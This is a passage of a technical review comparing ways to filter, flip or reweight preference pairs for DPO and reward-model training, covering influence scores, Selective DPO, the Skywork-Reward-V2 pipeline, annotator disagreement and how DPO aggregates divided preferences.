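Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pair with the largest remaining gap at every step takes fewer than half as many training steps as choosing at random. In their simulations, random choice needed about six times as many steps. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the developer rescores every pair after each update. A real filter scores each pair once, with a reward model that makes mistakes, so the result is little evidence about noisy data.

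### Middling influence

Zhang and colleagues start from a more direct question: how would training on one pair affect the model's loss on other pairs? Answering it exactly would mean retraining the model once without each pair. An influence function approximates the answer with gradients, the directions in which the model's parameters would move:

$$\text{IF}(d)\approx\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;d).$$

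The first gradient comes from the average loss on a validation set, and the second from the loss on the pair $d$. The product is large and positive if training on the pair would also lower the validation loss, and negative if it would raise that loss.

They tested this on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. After each pass of DPO, they sorted the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on one third at a time. With the lowest third, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero. With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

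Zhang and colleagues interpret the result for the highest third as overfitting, in which a few margins become very large while many others shrink. Making a large margin larger barely reduces the DPO loss, so the shrinking margins determine it.

Influence takes too long to compute for large models. Even with the 1B model, computing it for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours. Two scores, which took 5 minutes in total, replace it. One is the pair's implicit margin under the model being trained, after a single pass over the data. The other is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. Both scores correlate positively with influence. The final rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range on both.

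The rule kept 50–64% of UltraFeedback and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% in relative terms compared with the full set. For Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, the relative gain of 11.42% amounts to 8.8 percentage points. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval prompts for that model and Qwen3 8B. Each model is compared with its own version before DPO, so the win rates are much higher than on AlpacaEval 2.0.

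| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by an external reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM drops | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Random selection did not help, so the benefit does not come from having less data. An external reward model alone produced more than half of the gain for both models. Alignment potential did clearly worse than LossDiff-IRM on Llama but about as well on Qwen. Its average across four benchmarks was 6.4 points lower on Llama and 0.6 points lower on Qwen. The dropped pairs were poor training data but still had some value, because models trained on them beat their starting points on these prompts.

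Two details of the method make the size of the gain uncertain. The rule needs a validation set, which Zhang and colleagues took from UltraFeedback itself, so the rule can reflect biases in GPT-4's labels. They also tuned the percentile limits. If they chose the limits using results on the same benchmarks, the best setting would look somewhat better than it is.

Moderate values also did better in work on external rewards. Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that pairing responses from well-separated reward intervals worked better than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This fits the earlier point that a reward model's errors have usually inflated the top score and depressed the bottom one. Wide gaps short of the widest available can therefore be useful.

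### Removing the hardest pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. This is nearly the opposite of what Qi and colleagues conclude.

Their first experiment tracked when a model learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. They ran DPO 40 times, with four models and ten random subsets of the training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property of a pair.

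Tracking every pair throughout training is expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper measure:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a copy of the model on each half.
2. Use each copy to compute the DPO loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, then average the three losses for each pair.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, usually in order from easy to hard.

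DPO loss falls as the signed implicit margin rises, so this amounts to dropping the pairs with the lowest implicit margins. No copy scores a pair it has trained on, so memorised labels cannot inflate the margins.

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained without the hardest 40–50% of pairs, both on UltraFeedback and on a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM, by 9.4 points on average. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

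On AlpacaEval 2.0, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Mistral 7B and 24.9% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. The baselines come from another paper, and Gao and colleagues tuned their own learning rate, so these gains may partly reflect better training settings. The comparison judged by ArmoRM is better evidence for the filter because it used the same settings for both methods. Raw win rates rose even more, by 16.4 and 9.8 points, because the trained models tended to write longer answers.

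### Too hard or mislabelled

Gao and colleagues say that difficult pairs are not necessarily mislabelled. To test this, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the cleaner dataset, and performance still fell when the model reached them. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many could still have been. If 30% had been wrong, reversing them all would have left 70% wrong.

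A more selective test reversed only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Either wrong labels explain only a small part of the harm, or ArmoRM misses many of them.

Their best evidence for difficulty comes from varying model size. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the cleaner dataset, ten times each, and fitted a curve to the results. Performance peaked when the smallest model was trained on the easiest 64% of pairs and the largest on the easiest 81%. Label errors alone do not obviously explain this shift, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. But wrong labels might also harm larger models less, and the peak of a fitted curve is a rough estimate.

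Wibisono and colleagues (2026) assumed an oracle reward model, one that is always right, and found that training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as training on the full set. Since an oracle makes no scoring errors, cleaner scores cannot explain the value of the easy pairs. But because the easy pairs only matched the full set and did not beat it, the result shows that the harder pairs added little, not that they did damage.

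Dropping hard pairs can also weaken a skill. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues point out that mathematical pairs are often hard, and that the model sometimes gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The Gemma model was largely unaffected, at 43.7% compared with 44.4%.

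### How much depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues report that their rule selected more similar subsets for models of the same family than for models of different families, and they present this as evidence that a pair can help one model and harm another. The result shows that the influence scores differ between models, but it is weaker evidence that individual pairs do harm, because the scores are estimates. A direct test would be to train one model on the subset chosen for another.

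Gao and colleagues ran such a test by training a 7B model on an ordering computed with a 3B model. The 7B model still improved, but slightly less than with its own ordering. Qi and colleagues found even less dependence on the model used for selection. They selected Skywork pairs with Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 in turn, and the resulting reward models were 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% accurate. They infer that the same pairs are hard for every model, but the three models could also have selected different subsets that were equally useful.

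Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from 1B and 3B Llama models correlate strongly, which also suggests that pairs have a shared level of difficulty, with a smaller part that varies by model. A developer can therefore expect much of the benefit from scores computed with a small related model. Computing them with the model in training may add a few points but can take considerable extra work. Selective DPO trains six additional copies of the model, but Qi and colleagues needed only 83 minutes for scoring and training together, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full Skywork set.

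### Comparing the designs

The four filters differ in so many ways that their results rarely contradict one another directly.

| Study | Whose margin | Sign | Pairs kept | Data and labels | Models trained | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | An outside Llama 3 8B after preference training | Signed | Lowest 10% | Several datasets, human and synthetic labels | 2B reward model, 8B chat model with DPO | RewardBench, GPT-4o |
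| Huang and colleagues | A reward model and the starting model | Absolute | Top 40% by alignment potential | UltraFeedback prompts, labels from the same reward model | 8B and 9B, mainly SimPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model in training after one pass, plus a copy trained on validation pairs | Signed | Middle 50–64% | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 410M to 8B, DPO and SLiC | Language model, against the starting model |
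| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the model in training, on unseen pairs | Signed | Highest 50–60% | UltraFeedback and a cleaner set of 7,000 pairs | 7B to 9B, DPO | ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2.0 and others |

"Small margin" also has two meanings here, close to zero and far below zero. Suppose four pairs all have an external margin of 5, but implicit margins of 6, 0.5, −0.5 and −6. If every study used the same implicit margin and kept two of the four pairs, they would choose as follows:

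| Rule | 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest implicit margin (Deng and colleagues) | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Lowest validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Alignment potential (Huang and colleagues) | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Middle range (Zhang and colleagues) | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Lowest signed margin (Qi and colleagues) | Drop | Drop | Keep | Keep |

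Gao and colleagues therefore agree with Deng and colleagues, though one paper describes its method in terms of difficulty and the other in terms of margins. Four of the five rules drop the pair at −6, which the policy most strongly contradicts.

There is also little real conflict between alignment potential and BeeS, which favours large margins from both sources. Both favour large external margins, but they measure different things with the implicit margin. For alignment potential, Huang and colleagues measure what the starting model prefers before any preference training, so a large implicit margin means that the model may have nothing left to learn from the pair. For BeeS, Deng and colleagues measure how far training on 2,000 other pairs shifted a small model towards the chosen response, so a large implicit margin means that the label fits a pattern the small model learned from those pairs.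 A pair can be new to the starting model and still fit that pattern, in which case both filters would keep it.

The dispute over the largest implicit margins may have a similar explanation. Zhang and colleagues dropped the pairs with these margins, while Deng and colleagues trained only on them and got better results than with the full set in three of their four 8B settings. Zhang and colleagues computed their margins after the model had trained for one pass over the same pairs, so a very large margin may mark a pair that the model had already learned or memorised. Deng and colleagues computed theirs with a small model that had not been trained on most of the pairs it scored.

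### Contradictions that remain

The results for the lowest signed margins are harder to reconcile. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues matched the performance of training on the full set by using only the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative margins, and their model performed much worse than before training. Those 2,000 pairs are only 3% of the dataset, so their margins are more extreme than those of the lowest 10% as a whole, but that 10% should include similarly extreme pairs.

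Qi and colleagues also compared their method with Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, with each keeping 10% of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the easy pairs chosen by Selective DPO scored 16.7%, below the 17.5% for random pairs. The test is unfair to Selective DPO, which normally keeps half of that dataset, and Gao and colleagues report that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest and hurts performance. The comparison suggests that easy pairs are a poor choice when very few pairs are kept, but Deng and colleagues' success with the top 10% of margins contradicts even this.

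Results for reward models trained on HH show a similar conflict. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest absolute margins, accuracy fell below 50%. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the lowest signed margins and reached 70.5% on RewardBench, ahead of random selection. The two groups used different scoring models and tests, and Lin and colleagues' scoring model had trained on most of HH. Pairs with margins close to zero under that model are ones it failed to fit even after seeing the labels, so they may be unusually noisy.

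One possible explanation is that the Llama model Qi and colleagues used is a poor judge of these labels. The pairs with its lowest margins would then have mostly correct labels, and perhaps longer and more varied responses, so training on them would do no harm. Blind human judgements of a few hundred of the selected pairs would test this.

A controlled experiment with one dataset and one starting model could settle much of the rest. Researchers would sort the pairs into ten equal groups by signed margin, once for each scoring model. They would then train on each group and on random groups of the same size, with the same number of updates and several runs each. If a different group gave the best results when only the scoring model changed, the choice of scoring model would explain the conflict. If the best group stayed the same across scoring models but changed when the experiment was repeated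 with another starting model, that would be strong evidence that the right pairs depend on the model being trained.

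## What people say about the pairs that filters keep, flip or drop

Most of the training experiments described so far used language models or reward models as judges instead of people. A more direct test is to show people the filtered pairs and ask whether they agree with the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for the filter used for a family of eight reward models.

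### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Stage 1 of their pipeline covers about a million of these pairs and repeats the following steps eight times:

1. Language models describe each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge it.
2. Human annotators check some of the pairs. They must look up factual claims with a search engine and may consult language models, but they make the final decision themselves. Their labels form the "gold" set.
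3. The team trains a reward model on machine-labelled ("silver") pairs, tests it on the gold set, and searches the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. These labels join the silver set.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or at most 0.3% of the pool.

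Stage 2 covers the rest of the pool without human help. It uses the best reward model from Stage 1 and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair stays in the dataset if its label matches the gold model's preference and also matches that of either the best model or the language-model judges. This is slightly looser than a consensus filter, because a pair can stay even when the best model disagrees with its label.

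The pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Liu and colleagues then experimented with reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding those pairs back. Their descriptions don't make clear whether both reward models had to reject a label before the researchers flipped it.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks and accuracy on one of them, PPE Preference, which consists of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

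| Reward model | Seven benchmarks | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, kept pairs only | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with flipped pairs added | 88.6 | 79.8 |

The model in the first row supplied the external margins for BeeS. The new models also had far more training data, so filtering does not account for the whole gain. But in an earlier version of the project, training on 12 million extra unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over a model trained only on the small starting set.

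### How often people agreed with the filter

Liu and colleagues drew random samples of kept and flipped pairs and asked people which response was better. Agreement means that people chose the response originally labeled as better in a kept pair, or the other response in a flipped pair.

| Filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 8B | 69% | 57% |
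| Older Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Most of the improvement comes from using better reward models. Combining the two older models gave no gain over the Gemma model alone. The gold model alone came within 2 points of the final filter on kept pairs and within 4 points on flipped pairs.

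Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs people judged, who the judges were, or whether they could see the original label. The sample size matters for the last two rows. If each figure comes from a separate sample, distinguishing 86% from 84% would take about 2,500 pairs per filter, and distinguishing 92% from 88% would take about 450. Even 100 pairs per filter would be enough to detect the much larger gap between the older models and the final filter.

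The best and gold models both depend on the same human labels. The gold model learned from them directly, while the best model learned from labels that language models produced using them as examples. The team also selected the best model for its accuracy on the gold set. If the judges in the final check were the same annotators or followed the same guidelines, the 86% and 92% partly measure how well the models learned one team's standards.

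Assuming that each model supports three-quarters of the original labels gives a rough estimate of how much the shared errors reduce agreement with people. Under that assumption, the table implies that people agree with a little under two-thirds of all the labels in the pool. If the older models' errors were independent, people should agree with about 77% of the original labels that both models support and 78% of the flips that both favour, compared with the reported 71% and 60%. For the best and gold models, the expected figures are 91% and 98%, compared with the reported 86% and 92%. Part of the shortfall on flips could also come from the flipping rule, if it reversed labels that only one model disagreed with.

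### Flipping compared with dropping

A consensus filter drops pairs whose label every source contradicts, as well as pairs on which the sources disagree with each other. Flipping the label recovers the first kind. In the earlier example of two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, both contradict the label in 14% of pairs, and they split on another 32%. In a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, flipping the 14% would return about 8,600 pairs to the training set.

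About 76% of the flipped labels would be right, compared with 99% of the kept labels. Wrong labels are rare, so the judges' own mistakes make up a larger share of the contradictions. With three judges, flipping would recover only 9% of the pairs, but 93% of their new labels would be right.

People agreed with fewer of the older Skywork models' flips than of their keeps. With the final filter, they agreed with more of the flips than of the keeps. This may be because the flipped pairs contained more obvious mistakes, while the kept pairs included many near-ties where people could prefer either response.

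Whether flipping helps also depends on human guidance. In the earlier version of the project, Liu and colleagues tracked benchmark averages over the starting set and eight rounds of Stage 1. With human-guided labels, adding flipped pairs raised the average every time, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. When language models and the best reward model did the filtering without human examples, adding flipped pairs lowered the average in seven of nine comparisons. After the eighth round, the human-guided version with flips averaged 83.0, and the automatic version averaged 74.5.

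Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared dropping and flipping directly. They used six public reward models as a committee on four datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. One rule dropped or flipped a pair only if all six models contradicted its label, and the other required only a majority. Both rules are more lenient than a consensus filter. The table shows how often the resulting model won or tied against one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4o. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%.

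| Dataset | All six contradict: drop / flip | Majority contradicts: drop / flip |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 61.5% / 62.5% | 70.5% / 69.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.0% / 63.0% | 65.0% / 63.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 52.5% / 55.5% | 77.0% / 55.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 52.0% / 42.0% | 75.0% / 49.5% |

Under the majority rule, dropping pairs worked better than flipping them on all four datasets, though the differences on the first two are too small to mean much. We would expect this from ordinary public reward models. If people would agree with only 57–61% of the flips, as they did for the older Skywork models, about 40% of the flipped labels are wrong by human standards, and training on them teaches the model little.

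The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to interpret. A reward model scored answers from the model trained on the original data at 6.3 on average. Dropping the pairs that all six committee members contradicted lowered this to 3.3, while dropping every pair that a majority contradicted raised it to 8.5. The second rule drops all the pairs that the first does and more, so such large changes in opposite directions may come partly from unstable training.

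### Why people disagree

So far, a label that people reject has counted as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where that assumption may fail. It uses the individual judgements behind two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

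The team then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

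Refusals were another common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, where annotators differed on whether a model should refuse and how it should phrase a refusal. Overall, Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as style, complexity and unclear prompts. In one example, the prompt is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is wrong.

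These percentages come from small samples, with 100 pairs per dataset used to develop the categories and 50 more to test them. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. Readers may also notice a difference in length more easily than a factual error that misled one annotator. Still, the figures make it unlikely that carelessness causes most disagreement between people.

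HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement. Experiments that filter it therefore start from data where people agree more than usual, and they may understate how many differences in taste a filter would remove from other datasets.

### Large margins on disputed pairs

A margin filter would cause less trouble here if reward models gave disputed pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring the chance that a random pair on which annotators strongly disagreed has a smaller margin than a random pair on which they agreed. A reward source whose margins don't distinguish the two kinds of pair scores 50%.

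On MultiPref, the older Gemma-based Skywork model scored 49.4%. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 40.0%, which means it tended to give disputed pairs larger margins than agreed ones. Reward models that the team trained on the two datasets scored 44–49%, even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of just the majority's. Selecting pairs with large margins would leave many of these disputed pairs in the training set, each with a label that only some people support.

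This test used one reward model at a time. Disagreement between two reward models might be a better sign that people would disagree, but shared training data could make both models score the same response higher.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a range of rewards for each response. One predicts a mean and a variance, and learns to match the proportions of annotators who strongly preferred one response, slightly preferred one or rated the two as tied. It flags a pair as disputed if the means are close or the variances are large. This model ordered preferences about as accurately as the ordinary ones and scored 61.5% on the dispute test for MultiPref and 58.2% for HelpSteer2. Another design, which predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Even that model gets more than a third of the comparisons wrong, which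 is too many to rely on it alone to identify pairs that are matters of taste.

Model judges have the same weakness. A judge given a widely used prompt named a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of high-agreement pairs. When one response in a disputed pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Removing one side of such disputes could therefore raise or lower win rate, depending on which kind of response the judge favors.

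### What DPO learns from a divided group

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied the effect of leaving conflicting preferences in the data. They built synthetic conversations about global issues from survey answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, so that each opinion appeared as often as it did in the survey. They then trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B with DPO. The reward margins rose on test pairs where the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but were negative and kept falling on pairs where it expressed the least common one.

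Some of this is unavoidable, because if two people label the same pair in opposite ways, a single model's margin for one label is exactly the negative of its margin for the other. The more serious problem is that DPO greatly exaggerates the majority preference. The formula that Chen and colleagues use for the ideal implicit margin gives 13.9 for an 80–20 split when $\beta=0.1$. At that margin, the trained model's odds of giving the majority response instead of the minority one are about a million times the reference model's, so a view held by one person in five can almost disappear from its answers.

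Yao and colleagues propose a method in which the model first selects an opinion, at about the rate it occurs in the group, and then learns which response best expresses that opinion. The method matched the target distributions more closely than DPO did. It needs data that link each response to an opinion, which ordinary preference datasets lack. The tests used small models and structured tasks.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a more general analysis that divides people into types with different rewards. They argue that a single model for everyone should maximise the average reward. With unlimited data, DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset.

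In one of their examples, three equally common types of people rate summaries as follows:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but types A and C each prefer them to short ones 73% of the time, and types B and C each prefer them to long ones at the same rate. Medium summaries therefore beat either alternative 50.3% of the time, and DPO ranks them first.

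The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. A different mix of alternatives would change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. A filter that removes some kinds of response more often than others changes this mix, so it could alter the preferences DPO learns even if annotators had labeled every remaining pair honestly.

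### A theoretical case for unanimity

Surprisingly, the same analysis gives an argument for keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Suppose that one person of each type labels every pair, and let $\Delta_u$ be the reward lead of the first response for type $u$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the first response are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

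The exponent is the number of types multiplied by the average reward margin. We can therefore recover the average reward from unanimous votes, but not from a mixture of anonymous labels.

For long against medium summaries, the three people's leads are 3, −1 and −1. All three choose long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. Unanimous votes therefore favour long by 2.7 to 1, in line with the average reward, although individual votes narrowly favour medium. Keeping only unanimous votes discards more than 90% of the data.

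Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable under certain conditions. With more than three types, any DPO-like loss that learns the right policy from enough data must ignore every pair with a disagreement. In an experiment, they relabelled HH using three simulated types that preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training a Llama 3 8B model with DPO on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. This result supports training on unanimous labels, but they redrew the three votes for each pair until all three matched. No pairs were lost, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a smaller dataset.

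The result offers little support for a consensus filter built from reward models. The proof requires a new, partly random vote from every type of person, but a reward model gives the same answer each time. In the summary example, two reward models trained on everyone's labels would both score medium slightly higher. A filter that used them would keep the labels that favour medium and discard those that favour long, which is the opposite of the result from unanimous votes.

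The loss must also multiply the model's margin by the number of types. Ordinary DPO omits this step, so it would learn margins three times too large from unanimous votes by three types.

### Removing only clear errors

A developer can reply that a consensus filter is meant to catch clear errors, such as a wrong sum or broken code, and that disputes over taste are secondary. The Skywork data partly support this, since language models classed about 75% of the Stage 1 pairs as objective and 74% as low in controversy. Liu and colleagues also observed in early tests that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. They call this finding under-studied, but it suggests that keeping every conflict in the data would not by itself teach a model to account for different views.

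The filter does not distinguish labeling errors from real differences in preference. If 30% of people prefer a concise answer, 70% prefer a detailed one, and both reward models score the detailed answer higher, a consensus filter drops the minority's labels and makes the preference for detail look unanimous. Flipping distorts the data further by recording those labels as preferences for the detailed answer.

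Flipping is therefore riskier when the answers differ in taste, though it saves a useful pair when one of them gets a sum wrong. A developer could confine both operations to prompts with a checkable answer, using the objectivity and controversy labels in the Stage 1 descriptions. In a human check of 500 descriptions, the language models' objectivity label was right 87.4% of the time and their controversy label 90.6%. Liu and colleagues did not break down their agreement rates for kept and flipped pairs by these labels, so it is unknown whether the 92% also holds for subjective prompts. They acknowledge that their guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences and that they have not investigated the flipped pool thoroughly.

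### Soft labels and graded margins

Soft labels keep a disputed pair and record how many people preferred each response. The DPO loss then weights both outcomes by their share of the votes, like the many-annotator loss in Lin and colleagues' argument. With a 70–30 split and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of 8.5 and rises if the margin widens further. Label smoothing, by contrast, assumes the same doubt about every pair. The main drawback of soft labels is that they need many annotations per pair, because a few votes give only a rough estimate. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the estimated share is 75%, with a standard error of about 22 points.

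Soft labels stop the model from treating a divided vote as unanimous, but they do not make it reproduce the split in votes. A margin of 8.5 still multiplies the odds in favour of the majority response by nearly 5,000.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adjust the margin instead. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times, as a cheap substitute for ten annotators. If $k$ of $n$ judgements favour one response, the required margin is

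$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2},$$

and the reward model's loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, where $\Delta$ is its own margin for the human label. A 5–5 split gives $m=0$, a 7–3 split 0.4 and a unanimous vote 1. The model must therefore separate the two responses more widely when the simulated annotators agree.

Three people then estimated how many of ten users would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs whose prompts have one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The correlation rose on the prompts where a gain would be expected, but the gain is small for a test of only 150 pairs.

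The formula also has two weaknesses. An evenly split pair gets the ordinary loss, which still pushes the model towards whichever response the original annotator chose. And because $m$ uses an absolute value, a pair gets the largest required margin even when all ten simulated judgements contradict the human label. Using the share of judgements that support the label would fix the second problem. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that repeated samples from one language model may reflect that model's uncertainty more than the range of human opinion.

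Shirali and colleagues suggest that developers who know each annotator's group train a separate reward model for each group, average the scores and relabel the pairs with the average. This uses the disputed pairs and preserves how strongly each group feels. It requires enough labels to train every model, and someone must decide how much weight each group gets.

### Sending disputed pairs to people

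Human review of a whole dataset is expensive, but reviewing only the pairs on which reward sources disagree is more affordable. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between \$0.10 and \$0.70. If two judges disagree on 32% of pairs, about 19,600 pairs in a dataset the size of UltraFeedback would need review. At those prices, labeling each pair once would cost roughly \$2,000 to \$14,000 and take Skywork's team seven to ten weeks.

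Human labels improved the reward model more when annotators had more information and tools. Liu and colleagues tested three set-ups, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Adding the language models' descriptions of each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2.

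Tools help most where there is a fact to check. When people relabelled gold pairs without language-model tools, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. When people disagree over taste, one more label only adds another person's preference, and a developer would need several reviewers to estimate how opinion divides. Skywork's annotators instead gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair they could not decide on.
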